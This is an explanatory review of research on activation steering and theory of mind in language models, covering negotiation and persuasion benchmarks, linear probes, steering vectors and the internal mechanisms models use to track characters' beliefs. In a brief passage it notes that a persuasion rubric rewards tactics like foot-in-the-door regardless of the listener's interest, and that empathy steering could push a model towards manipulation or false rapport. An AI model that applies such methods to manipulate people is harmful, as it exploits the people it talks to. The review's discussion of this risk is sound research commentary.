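# Steering the Social Behaviour of Language Models Through Their Internal Activations

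## What does it mean to steer social behaviour from inside a language model?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's instructions and trained weights stay the same. Researchers first used it on fairly coarse qualities of text, such as topic and sentiment. More recently they have tried it and closely related methods on social behaviour, such as how a model negotiates, persuades, comforts someone or works with other agents.

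Part of that work starts from a mismatch between what a model can infer about someone and how it acts towards them. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) illustrates this with a negotiation over camping supplies in which the model's partner wants firewood. The model correctly identifies what the partner wants when asked, but offers water when given only a general instruction to negotiate. It makes a sensible offer when the instruction also reminds it to consider the partner's mental state. This illustration does not show how often models behave this way, but it suggests that the model already contains the information needed for a sensible offer, and that an internal change might have the same effect as the reminder.

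The game comes from CaSiNo, a collection of negotiations between people playing campsite neighbours. In the version that *MindDial* (2023) uses, there are three units each of food, water and firewood, and players can only divide them in whole units. Each player privately ranks the items as high, medium or low priority, and if a player rejects the final deal, both get nothing. Players therefore benefit from finding out what the other side wants. If one ranks water first and the other ranks firewood first, each can take all three units of their favourite while the other gives up little.

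### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and to others. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because attributing them helps to predict what others will do. Applied to a language model, the phrase describes what its responses show and leaves open whether the model has a mind of its own.

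Research on dialogue often divides mental states into beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a test built on the camping negotiations, defines each narrowly. A desire is a participant's order of preference among the items. A belief is what one participant thinks the other's order is, and unlike a desire, it can be false. An intention is what a speaker is trying to do with a particular utterance, such as build rapport, discover the other side's preferences or appeal to fairness.

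One of their dialogues shows how the recorded desires and beliefs shift. In the third round, the second participant says that food is really important and water is not, and asks for three firewood, two food and one water. The annotators rank this person's desires as food, then firewood, then water, and record that the first participant believes this is the order. In the next round, the second participant gives up a unit of food but still insists on all the firewood. The annotators then rank firewood first and update the first participant's belief as well.

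Annotations like these are mental-state labels. They can serve as a test's answer key or as training data, but they are interpretations, and annotators do not always agree on them. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.83 for a participant's highest preference and 0.72 for the middle one.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used repeatedly in this research, has 32 layers. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the extended text, which includes the model's own earlier words.

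An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a residual stream, a running vector for each token. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer reads it and adds its result. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The vector may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Components called attention heads move information between tokens by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's.

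Each layer adds its output to the model's activations, so an experimenter can add a vector in the same way. A vector added after layer 10 reaches layer 11 just as if layer 10 had produced it.

Attention heads are also how a prompt affects a reply. If the prompt includes an instruction to think about the partner's wishes, the heads carry information from the tokens of that instruction into the streams of later tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) therefore treats prompting as a kind of activation steering that makes a different change at each token.

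Before changing activations, researchers usually try to read them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to recover some property from activations, such as which item a speaker wants most. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to test whether and how they change the output.

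### Four places to intervene

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares a model's possible behaviour to a landscape. Training reshapes the landscape, a prompt changes the starting point, and steering diverts the path across it. This gives four kinds of intervention, because training can change either a few layers or all of them.

| Where | What changes | Access needed | Data needed |
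|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The text the model reads | Text access | None, or a few worked examples |
| Activations at run time | The vectors inside the model during a reply | Open weights, or control of the system that runs the model | Contrasting texts, sometimes only two |
| A few layers, by training | Small added weights in those layers | Open weights and hardware for training | Labelled examples: 1,335 for negotiation in *CoSToM* |
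| The whole model, by training | All the weights | Open weights, or a training service from the model's owner | Large sets of examples or human preferences |

The practical difference is between the first row and the rest. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), whose *Activation Addition* is an early and influential version of the method, point out that the method needs access to the model's intermediate activations, which an ordinary programming interface does not provide. The company that runs a closed model can steer it this way, but its customers can't unless the company builds the option for them. Li and colleagues list the need for open weights among their limitations, and they used two open models of roughly seven and eight billion parameters.

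Training a few layers usually means adding LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights attached to layers whose original weights stay frozen. *CoSToM* takes this approach, although its full title refers to steering. It uses mental-state labels to train adapters in the early layers, so that the model produces different activations by itself. Strictly speaking, activation steering leaves the weights unchanged, but the field uses the term loosely. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, prefer "representation engineering" as a name for both approaches because some methods change the activations through the weights.

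The four methods also differ in how easily an operator can undo them. An operator can delete a prompt, switch off a vector between replies, or detach an adapter, but undoing full training means returning to a saved copy of the model. Training can do more, though. Turner and colleagues doubt that adding vectors could teach a model a new skill. If they are right, steering can only help where the model already has most of the ability the task requires. The firewood scene is an attractive target because it looks like such a case.

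### The steering formula

The most common form of activation steering is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation the model uses in the rest of its computation. To get v, researchers run the model on texts that show some trait and texts that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the first.

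Suppose activations had only two dimensions. The mean activation is (2, 1) for supportive texts and (1, 1) for neutral texts, so v = (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0). The second number is the same in both means, so it cancels out. If the model's activation partway through a reply is h = (1, 0.5), steering with α = 2 changes it to (1, 0.5) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 0.5). This moves the activation along the supportive direction and leaves the second number unchanged. A negative α would move it in the opposite direction.

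In practice, a vector never captures only the intended difference, because two sets of texts always differ in more than one respect. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) built a vector for emotional support from about 22 texts. They wrote one message that offers sympathy and a willingness to listen, and another that sets the feelings aside and asks for the logical next step. They then used GPT-4 to produce at least ten more of each, and cut or padded all the texts to the same length because the difference between the means might otherwise partly reflect length.

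They label the second set neutral in their equation, but the message they wrote for it is plainly dismissive. The choice of contrast changes the steering vector. If dismissive texts in the toy example had the mean (0, 1), v would be (2, 0), and the same α = 2 would move h to (5, 0.5). Steering strengths from different studies therefore can't be compared without also knowing the size of the vectors. Chebrolu and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 4 and chose 2 for emotional dialogue, because above 2 the text lost fluency faster than it gained warmth.

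The formula also doesn't specify which layer to change or at which tokens. In its basic form, v is fixed in advance, regardless of the conversation's topic. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered one wrote that the other person was beautiful and that it wanted to be with them forever. The steered text was more loving, but it was a very odd way to finish the sentence.

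### What "without prompts" means

Researchers try to remove, or make unnecessary, prompt scaffolding, which means instructions or extra steps that make the model reason about other people before it answers. The model still needs a prompt, and this usually includes a description of the task or the role. An agent still needs some way to learn, for example, that it is a buyer or that there are three units of firewood to divide.

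The emotional-support experiment by Chebrolu and colleagues comes close to steering from inside in the literal sense. The steered model receives only the conversation so far, while the prompted model it is compared with also gets a paragraph telling it to be emotionally intelligent and supportive. In the longer conversations, though, a second model plays the friend in need, and that model has a written role throughout. The steering also depends on written language, because the researchers derived the vector from 22 texts, which they processed once, beforehand.

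*CoSToM* is a less clear case. Li and colleagues describe giving the model task instructions instead of questions about mental states, but the sample prompts in their appendix still tell it to consider the other agent's desires, beliefs and intentions, "even those are not explicitly stated". If the scores come from prompts like these, the experiment measures what altered activations add to such an instruction and leaves open whether they could replace the instruction.

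### What counts as socially aligned

Socially aligned behaviour has no agreed definition. In practice, the term means whatever a study measures, which is usually some mixture of reading the other person accurately, using an appropriate tone, keeping to a role and being honest.

For the first of these, Li and colleagues use human annotators and model judges, which are language models that score replies against a written rubric. Replies get between 0 and 1 for reasoning about mental states, for coherence with the dialogue and for effective strategy. Under the negotiation rubric, a reply gets full marks in the first category only if it puts the inference into words, with phrases such as "You believe that", and gets zero if it has no psychological phrasing. An agent that simply handed over the firewood would therefore score zero for understanding its partner. The measure captures talk about mental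 states as well as the use of them, and an agent can do one without the other.

Tone is easier to measure. Chebrolu and colleagues count expressions of gratitude, apologies and hedges, and ask people to rate how well the emotion fits and how natural the reply sounds. Li and colleagues reproduce a dialogue that shows a role error. The model speaks for Bob and has to interest Alice in an electric violin, but without any training it sympathises with "Bob", losing track of which speaker it is. For honesty, Wehner and colleagues describe how researchers compare a model's activations under instructions to be honest and to lie, then use the difference as a steering direction.

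None of these measures assesses whether the other person ends up better off. The negotiation rubric in *CoSToM* at least rewards balanced trades and marks down pure self-interest. The persuasion rubric gives top marks to a compelling argument tailored to the listener, and its advanced techniques include "foot-in-the-door", where the persuader wins agreement to something small in order to get something larger. The score does not depend on whether Alice needs an electric violin. An accurate reading of her worries would help a dishonest salesman as much as it would help someone trying to advise her. Chebrolu and colleagues acknowledge that their method for making a model more empathetic could also steer it towards manipulation, emotional exploitation or a false rapport.

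## Where do prompts fall short in social dialogue?

Critics of prompting claim that models hold more information about other people than they use, that their performance depends on the wording of the prompt, and that mistakes in prompt scaffolding carry over into the reply. Evidence supports each claim, but much of it comes from older or smaller models, and a better prompt or a newer model sometimes fixes the problem.

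### Predicting and acting

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, or what they believe or want. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Most tests of language models measure only prediction. This is a reasonable shortcut with people because the two abilities usually go together, so someone who notices that an opponent always plays rock will start playing paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many language models can predict what an opponent will do but do not adapt their own play.

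In their experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. The researchers recorded how often each model correctly predicted the opponent's move, and they measured its play by its regret:

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r\*ₜ is the reward that the best strategy against this opponent would have earned. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, playing paper earns 1 every round, while choosing evenly among the three moves earns 0 on average, a regret of about 1 per round.

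| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Lookup-table learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama-2 70B predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but still played about as well as someone choosing at random. Choosing each move equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but this opponent was no longer unknown after a few rounds. The last row shows a simple program, without a language model, that learns which move works best.

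Adding the knowledge to the prompt did not close the gap. Mixtral still lost 0.64 per round when it received its own predictions, which were 92% accurate. Llama-3 70B lost 0.24 per round even when the prompt stated the opponent's actual next move. That loss fell to 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising the reward and, surprisingly, to 0.10 when the researchers then removed the table of payoffs, which gives the scoring rules. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to reasoning over long prompts, so part of the gap may have little to do with understanding other people.

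The DeepSeek model, a reasoning model trained to write out its working before it answers, beat the lookup table against the fixed opponent, although it was much worse at predicting that opponent's moves. Its results were mixed against tit-for-tat opponents, which responded to its own play. It did better than the lookup table in a coordination game but lost 0.91 per round at rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 89% of moves correctly but had a regret of 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the lookup table.

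Sometimes a prompt is enough. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues with a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. People usually take turns. GPT-4 could predict the alternating pattern when asked, but it kept choosing its own preferred option. Asking it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own improved coordination significantly. Riemer and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt on open models and found that it helped less.

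The gap between predicting and acting exists, but its size varies with the model, the game and the partner. The games also involve little conversation. Their results make the firewood example from *CoSToM* more plausible, but don't show how often a negotiating model fails to use something it has correctly inferred.

### Sensitivity to wording

The same experiments show how much the form of a question can matter. Mixtral reached its 96.7% accuracy when it only had to supply the next move in a long list, a format close to ordinary text continuation. Accuracy fell to 59.6% when the researchers asked for the prediction in a question, and to 33.5%, about the level of guessing among three moves, when they asked the model to reason step by step first. A prompt that works well for one task also may not work for another. Adding three worked examples to Llama-3's step-by-step prompt nearly halved its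 regret at rock-paper-scissors, from 0.21 to 0.12, but tripled it in the prisoner's dilemma, from 0.89 to 2.77.

The best-known evidence of this kind is now mostly of historical interest. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, started from a story that GPT-3.5 had handled well. Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and the model gave that answer a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label:

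- The bag is transparent. The model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.
- Sam cannot read: 98%.
- A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn: 97%.
- Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself: 87%.

An accidental extra space also changed one of the model's answers. An earlier version of the paper reported that the transparent bag reversed the model's answer to a second question as well, about what Sam is delighted to have found. Ullman later traced this result to the extra space, which came before one sentence. The model favoured popcorn (58%) with a single space and chocolate (53%) with two.

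Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

In January 2026, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn repeated the exercise with reasoning models in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have seen the originals in training, and gave each answer up to one point based on its result and the reasoning behind it. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini each scored 9.

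Reasoning may prevent mistakes like one Claude made without it. In the problem, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked only "Why?", Claude changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. It could solve the problem, but not reliably on the first try. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning mostly makes models more consistent at using abilities they already have.

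Two alterations accounted for about three quarters of the points the models lost. In one, the containers are transparent. In the other, the object sits on top of a container instead of inside it, so anyone who walks in can see where it is. Every model failed the second, and only GPT-5 got at least half marks on the first. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require a mental picture of the room. Or the models may recognise a famous test and give its usual answer. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called one of these stories "a classic false belief task", then gave the answer that would have been right if the object were hidden.

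Results they cite from Kim and colleagues point to a similar bias. On a set of reworded stories, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered every question about false beliefs correctly, but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions right. o1-preview had the better average, but it seems to have been biased towards answers in which people are mistaken.

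More reasoning does not always help. Van Duijn and colleagues report that reasoning models did worse than older ones at Decrypto, a word-guessing game. They also cite Gong and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks fell as models reasoned for longer. De Haan and colleagues say they cannot quantify the benefit of reasoning, partly because they could not give every model the same prompts and settings.

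However, the claim about wording is much weaker than it was in 2023. There is no longer good reason to expect a small change in a story to undo a strong reasoning model's answer, except in a few odd cases. The claim holds up better for models of seven or eight billion parameters that do not reason at length, such as those *CoSToM* uses. A larger model given an ordinary prompt may show the same improvement that steering produces in these models.

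### How a scaffold passes on a mistake

MindDial is a typical piece of prompt scaffolding. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling*, designed it to estimate what each speaker currently thinks and then write a reply that brings the two views together. In the camping negotiation, a model playing Alice goes through these steps at each turn:

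1. It answers a question about how it would split the water, firewood and food, given the conversation and its own priorities.
2. It answers a question about how it thinks Bob would split them.
3. The program copies both answers into a new prompt, which asks for Alice's next message and tells the model to "align your expected deals".

Suppose Bob mainly wants firewood, but at step 2 the model wrongly estimates that he expects all three units of water. The prompt at step 3 contains a definite split, "water: 0/3", with no alternatives and no indication of the model's confidence. The model still has access to the conversation and might detect the error, but its instructions are to work from the estimate, so it will probably offer Bob the water. The model then bases its next estimate on a conversation that includes this offer.

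Qiu and colleagues tested how much the estimates matter with another game, in which each player has a private list of friends and the two must find the one friend they share. They varied which model made the estimates for each model that wrote replies. Llama-2 7B was right about the partner's view 30% of the time, Llama-2 13B 38%, GPT-3.5 70% and GPT-4 76%. Better estimators led to more successful games. But Llama-2 7B did worse with its own estimates than with no scaffold, as did Llama-2 13B with estimates from either Llama model.

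This is good evidence that poor estimates do harm, although the estimators differed in more than accuracy. Li and colleagues make the same objection to adding inferred mental states as text, but do not measure the effect. They use their own version of MindDial as a baseline, and it infers beliefs, desires and intentions instead of expected deals.

### What prompting does well

Internal methods can pass on mistakes too, because strengthening activations that represent the wrong preference will not correct it. With a scaffold, the mistake at least appears as text, so a person can spot and correct a wrong entry such as "water: 0/3" before the reply is sent, or a program can check it against what Bob has said. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it also works with closed models.

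Van Duijn and colleagues describe another scaffold, thought-tracing, in which a model writes several hypotheses about someone's mental state and reweighs them as that person acts. It beat leading reasoning models on several theory-of-mind benchmarks with shorter reasoning.

Prompting also benefits directly from better models. In the mutual-friend game, the MindDial scaffold raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 11% to 24%, while GPT-4 reached 75% without it and 76% with it. Switching to GPT-4 helped far more than adding the scaffold. In the camping negotiation, though, MindDial raised the share of GPT-4's games that ended in an efficient deal from 8% to 20%. A deal is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

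However, MindDial needs two extra answers from a model before each reply, and its questions only make sense when the conversation has a definite goal. A question like "how will Bob split the firewood?" has no obvious equivalent when a friend wants to talk about a bad week.

### The two benchmarks

Much of the later evidence on internal methods rests on two sets of questions about dialogues. NegotiationToM uses human conversations from CaSiNo, a collection of camping negotiations. For each round, Chan and colleagues ask which item a participant gives high, medium or low priority, and which item the other participant thinks they give that priority. The labels are based on what the speakers have revealed so far, so early answers are often "not given", and a label may differ from the priorities the game assigned at the start.

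Each intention question is about a single utterance. Chan and colleagues converted CaSiNo's existing notes on negotiation strategy into nine classes, including undermining the other side's needs and having no clear intention. An utterance can have several labels. The models they tested did significantly worse than people, even when told to reason step by step.

*PersuasiveToM* (2025) applies the same three mental states to persuasion over several turns, with separate questions about the persuader and the person they are persuading. It adds questions about which persuasive strategy should come next and how well a strategy works. The conversation about the electric violin comes from this benchmark. The version Li and colleagues use has 2,222 test items, compared with 711 for negotiation.

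Both benchmarks mainly test literal theory of mind, because a model can answer every question correctly without writing a good reply. Their scores also need to be compared with chance. On a negotiation question about one preference, guessing at random among the three items and "not given" would be right a quarter of the time. For a complete ranking, which has six possible orders plus "not given", it would be right one time in seven. These baselines are rough, because some answers are more common than others and always giving the most common one would score higher.

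Li and colleagues' results for two untrained models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, look modest compared with these figures. On negotiation, the models were right about desires 38% to 45% of the time, beliefs 20% to 27% and intentions 8% to 18%. On persuasion, they were right about beliefs much more often, 62% to 82% of the time. But on questions about the persuader's desires, Llama got 38% right and Qwen got 98%. Such a large difference between models of similar size suggests that the score partly reflects how each model handles the form of the question.

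When asked directly what their negotiation partners wanted, these two models usually gave the wrong answer, so the firewood example can't be typical of them. Their scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can identify what their partners want but fail to act on it. The models may still have contained information that didn't reach their answers, but checking this requires looking at their activations.

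## Do language models represent what other people believe?

Steering can make a model take better account of other people only if the model already computes something about them that an experimenter can change. The most modest claim researchers have made about this is that a probe can read a story character's belief from a model's activations. A stronger claim is that changing those activations changes the model's answers about the character. The most ambitious is that the model has machinery specifically for minds, which it doesn't use for other outdated or mistaken information. Experiments with short stories give good support to the first two claims, but the most direct evidence mostly counts against the third.

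### Reading a belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from the BigToM test. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers gave each version to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

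| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The truth of the statement depends only on which milk it names, because the swap happens in both versions. Whether Noor believes the statement depends on both the milk it names and what she saw, and neither fact alone helps predict her belief. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it could not recover her belief from activations that held the two facts separately. If a probe succeeds, the model has probably already combined them.

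Probes on attention heads in most layers could predict whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but were more than 80% accurate on a small group in the middle layers.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran similar probes on the residual streams of 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, a probe could read the truth of a statement with 95% accuracy. Characters' beliefs were harder to read, but accuracy rose with model size, reaching about 60% for Pythia 12B and 80% for Llama-2 13B, which was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

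Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, helped the smaller models most. It raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy by up to 29 percentage points, enough to overtake the untuned 13B model, but barely helped the 70B model.

Wording also affected how accurately probes read characters' beliefs. Accuracy generally fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant statement from another story. It also tended to fall when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, although they had expected this to help. Telling the model what the character believed at the start raised accuracy. The truth of the statements remained easy to read throughout. A model's sensitivity to wording therefore comes partly from what it computes about the character before it starts to phrase an answer.

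A probe with up to 16,385 adjustable numbers might find a pattern in almost anything, so Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. These did no better than chance, so the original probes are unlikely to have just memorised their examples. They could still be detecting something that correlates with belief in this kind of story, rather than belief itself.

### Changing the answer

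To find out whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs in various directions while the model answered questions about the stories. They took most of the directions from the probes' weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, a story counts as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly.

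| Model and direction of steering | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, "it is not true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, "the character believes it but it is not true" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek 7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
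| DeepSeek 7B, "the character believes it but it is not true" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering along the direction for the character's belief made little difference, even though probes could read that belief well. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about what is true masked its effect. Steering along a direction from a probe trained to tell all four rows of Noor's table apart nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got completely right.

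Steering made DeepSeek much better at recognising mistaken beliefs but worse at recognising correct ones, so the share of stories it got completely right rose by only one percentage point. In effect, the model became more likely to answer that a character was wrong. GPT-4 got 97% of the stories completely right without steering.

The researchers then reused these directions on related questions, and a small part of the effect carried over. When Mistral predicted what a character would do, the share of stories it got completely right rose from 26% to 33%. When it inferred a belief from an action, the share rose from 16% to 22%, but its accuracy about correct beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. DeepSeek improved from 31% to 37% on predicting actions and fell from 29% to 28% on inferring beliefs.

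Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains with an ordinary steering vector, computed from correct and incorrect descriptions of a character's belief after the same story. The vector raised the share of stories that Llama-2 13B Chat got completely right from 47% to 91%. The model improved on both correct and mistaken beliefs, so a general tendency to call characters wrong can't explain the gain. The same vector raised its score from 38% to 54% on predicting actions and from 31% to 87% on inferring beliefs from actions.

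They interpret the vector as a direction for taking another person's perspective, but they built it by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, so it may partly represent correctness. Testing it on questions unrelated to minds would help settle this.

### How a model looks up a belief

These experiments show that certain activations influence the answer, but not how a model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with activation patching. Their stories all follow a similar pattern. For example, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The researchers then ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

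The model seems to find the answer as follows:

1. It marks the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a marker for being the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee get one for being the second. The markers for the people and containers are in place by layers 20 to 34.
2. Attention heads copy the markers for each person and container to the token for the drink. By layers 33 to 38, the residual stream at "coffee" holds "second person, second container" alongside its own marker, "second drink".
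3. When the question arrives, attention heads copy the markers for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt.
4. Attention matches these markers with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the marker "second drink". The last token carries this marker, without the word itself, in layers 34 to 52.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses the marker to find and retrieve the word "coffee".

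Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 "lookbacks". In each, the model places one copy of a marker beside the stored information and another where it will use that information, and attention connects the two. This makes sense for a model that processes text in order, because a later question can't affect how the model processes the earlier text about the coffee.

The most convincing evidence comes from a second story in which Carla and her cup appear first and the cup contains tea. When the researchers copied the last token's activations from that story into the original after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations contained the word. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. That makes sense if the copied activations meant "first drink", which is beer in the original story.

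The process changes if the story says that Bob can observe Carla. The model should then answer "coffee" instead of "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in the cup. It appears to give the sentence about observation its own marker and to use that marker between layers 24 and 31 to retrieve information about Carla. This information may be her place in the order, but stories with only two people aren't enough to determine whether it is.

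Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the account may not explain the model's failures. The researchers also report results for Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the steps are not specific to reasoning about minds, since the same lookups could answer a question about what Carla poured. The part that deals with who can see whom is the most likely to be specifically social.

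Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied a simpler case: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that several models of 7 to 14 billion parameters use two parts to answer a question about the cup's colour. A "slot", a small set of directions in activation space, holds a colour. A "router", at the end of the question, selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality.

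Changing the slot affected answers about reality almost as much as answers about belief, whereas changing the router switched the model from answering about reality to answering about belief. The researchers copied router activations from a sentence about someone's belief in another colour into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. Every time, the model instead gave the colour Anna believed in, not the colour from the other sentence. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

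A probe's accuracy at a position is not enough to show that it is a good place to steer. In one model, a probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished words from the sentence about belief from words in the one about reality. Yet the slot at that word does not make the selection, so steering it would change what the model says about the world as well as about Anna. Steele and colleagues also report, from a companion paper, that models use the same arrangement for fictional, hypothetical and past situations.

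### The "think" vector

Some of what looks like reasoning about beliefs may be a response to particular words. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Across the 16 versions of each scenario, the first character sometimes sees the move and sometimes doesn't, and the model completes a sentence like "John thinks the wine is in the" or "John goes to get the wine from the".

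The choice of verb strongly affected accuracy. Before instruction tuning, OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data is public, scored 56% on mistaken beliefs with "thinks" but only 4% with "goes to get". On correct beliefs, it scored 69% with "thinks" and 100% with "goes to get". With "thinks", the 13B version scored 94% on mistaken beliefs but only 19% on correct ones, so it usually gave the old location even when the character had watched the object move.

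The researchers then looked for this effect inside the instruction-tuned 7B model. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the wording of the final sentence. At layers 8 to 16, they subtracted the last-token activations for "goes to get" from those for "thinks". For each scenario they used a vector built from the other 11, so that it couldn't contain details of the story being tested. Adding or subtracting the vector had the clearest effects at layers 10 to 12.

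| Belief and wording | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief, "goes to get" | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Mistaken belief, "thinks" | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Correct belief, "goes to get" | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Correct belief, "thinks" | Little effect | More accurate |

Most of these results would make sense if the vector pushes the model towards the object's old location, whether or not the character knows about the move. But adding the vector should then have helped or had no effect in the mistaken-belief case with "thinks", and it hurt performance instead. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best there and that the extra push disrupted it.

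They trace the effect to how people use the verb "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually doesn't know whether Bo went, or knows that he didn't. If they knew he had gone, they would probably say "knows". A model trained on enough such sentences could learn to associate "thinks" with being wrong. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found a related effect in OLMo 2 13B, where verbs like "thinks" influenced the model's answers even when the character always knew where the object was.

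The association is not evidence that the model lacks any understanding of beliefs, and people show a similar effect. But a vector that captures the association can raise scores on questions about mistaken beliefs without making the model better at tracking who saw what. Kouwenhoven and colleagues have not yet tested whether their vector also changes answers to factual questions about the stories.

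### Beliefs, photographs and code

Psychologists who study theory of mind have long used a control task called the false photograph. Someone photographs an object, the object moves, and participants say where the photograph shows it. Like a mistaken belief, the photograph is out of date, but no mind is involved. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and many researchers take this as a sign of specialised machinery for thinking about minds.

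Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, made the same comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. They also used short Python programs. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old value when `a` changes, much as a photograph does. After `b = a`, `b` changes along with `a`.

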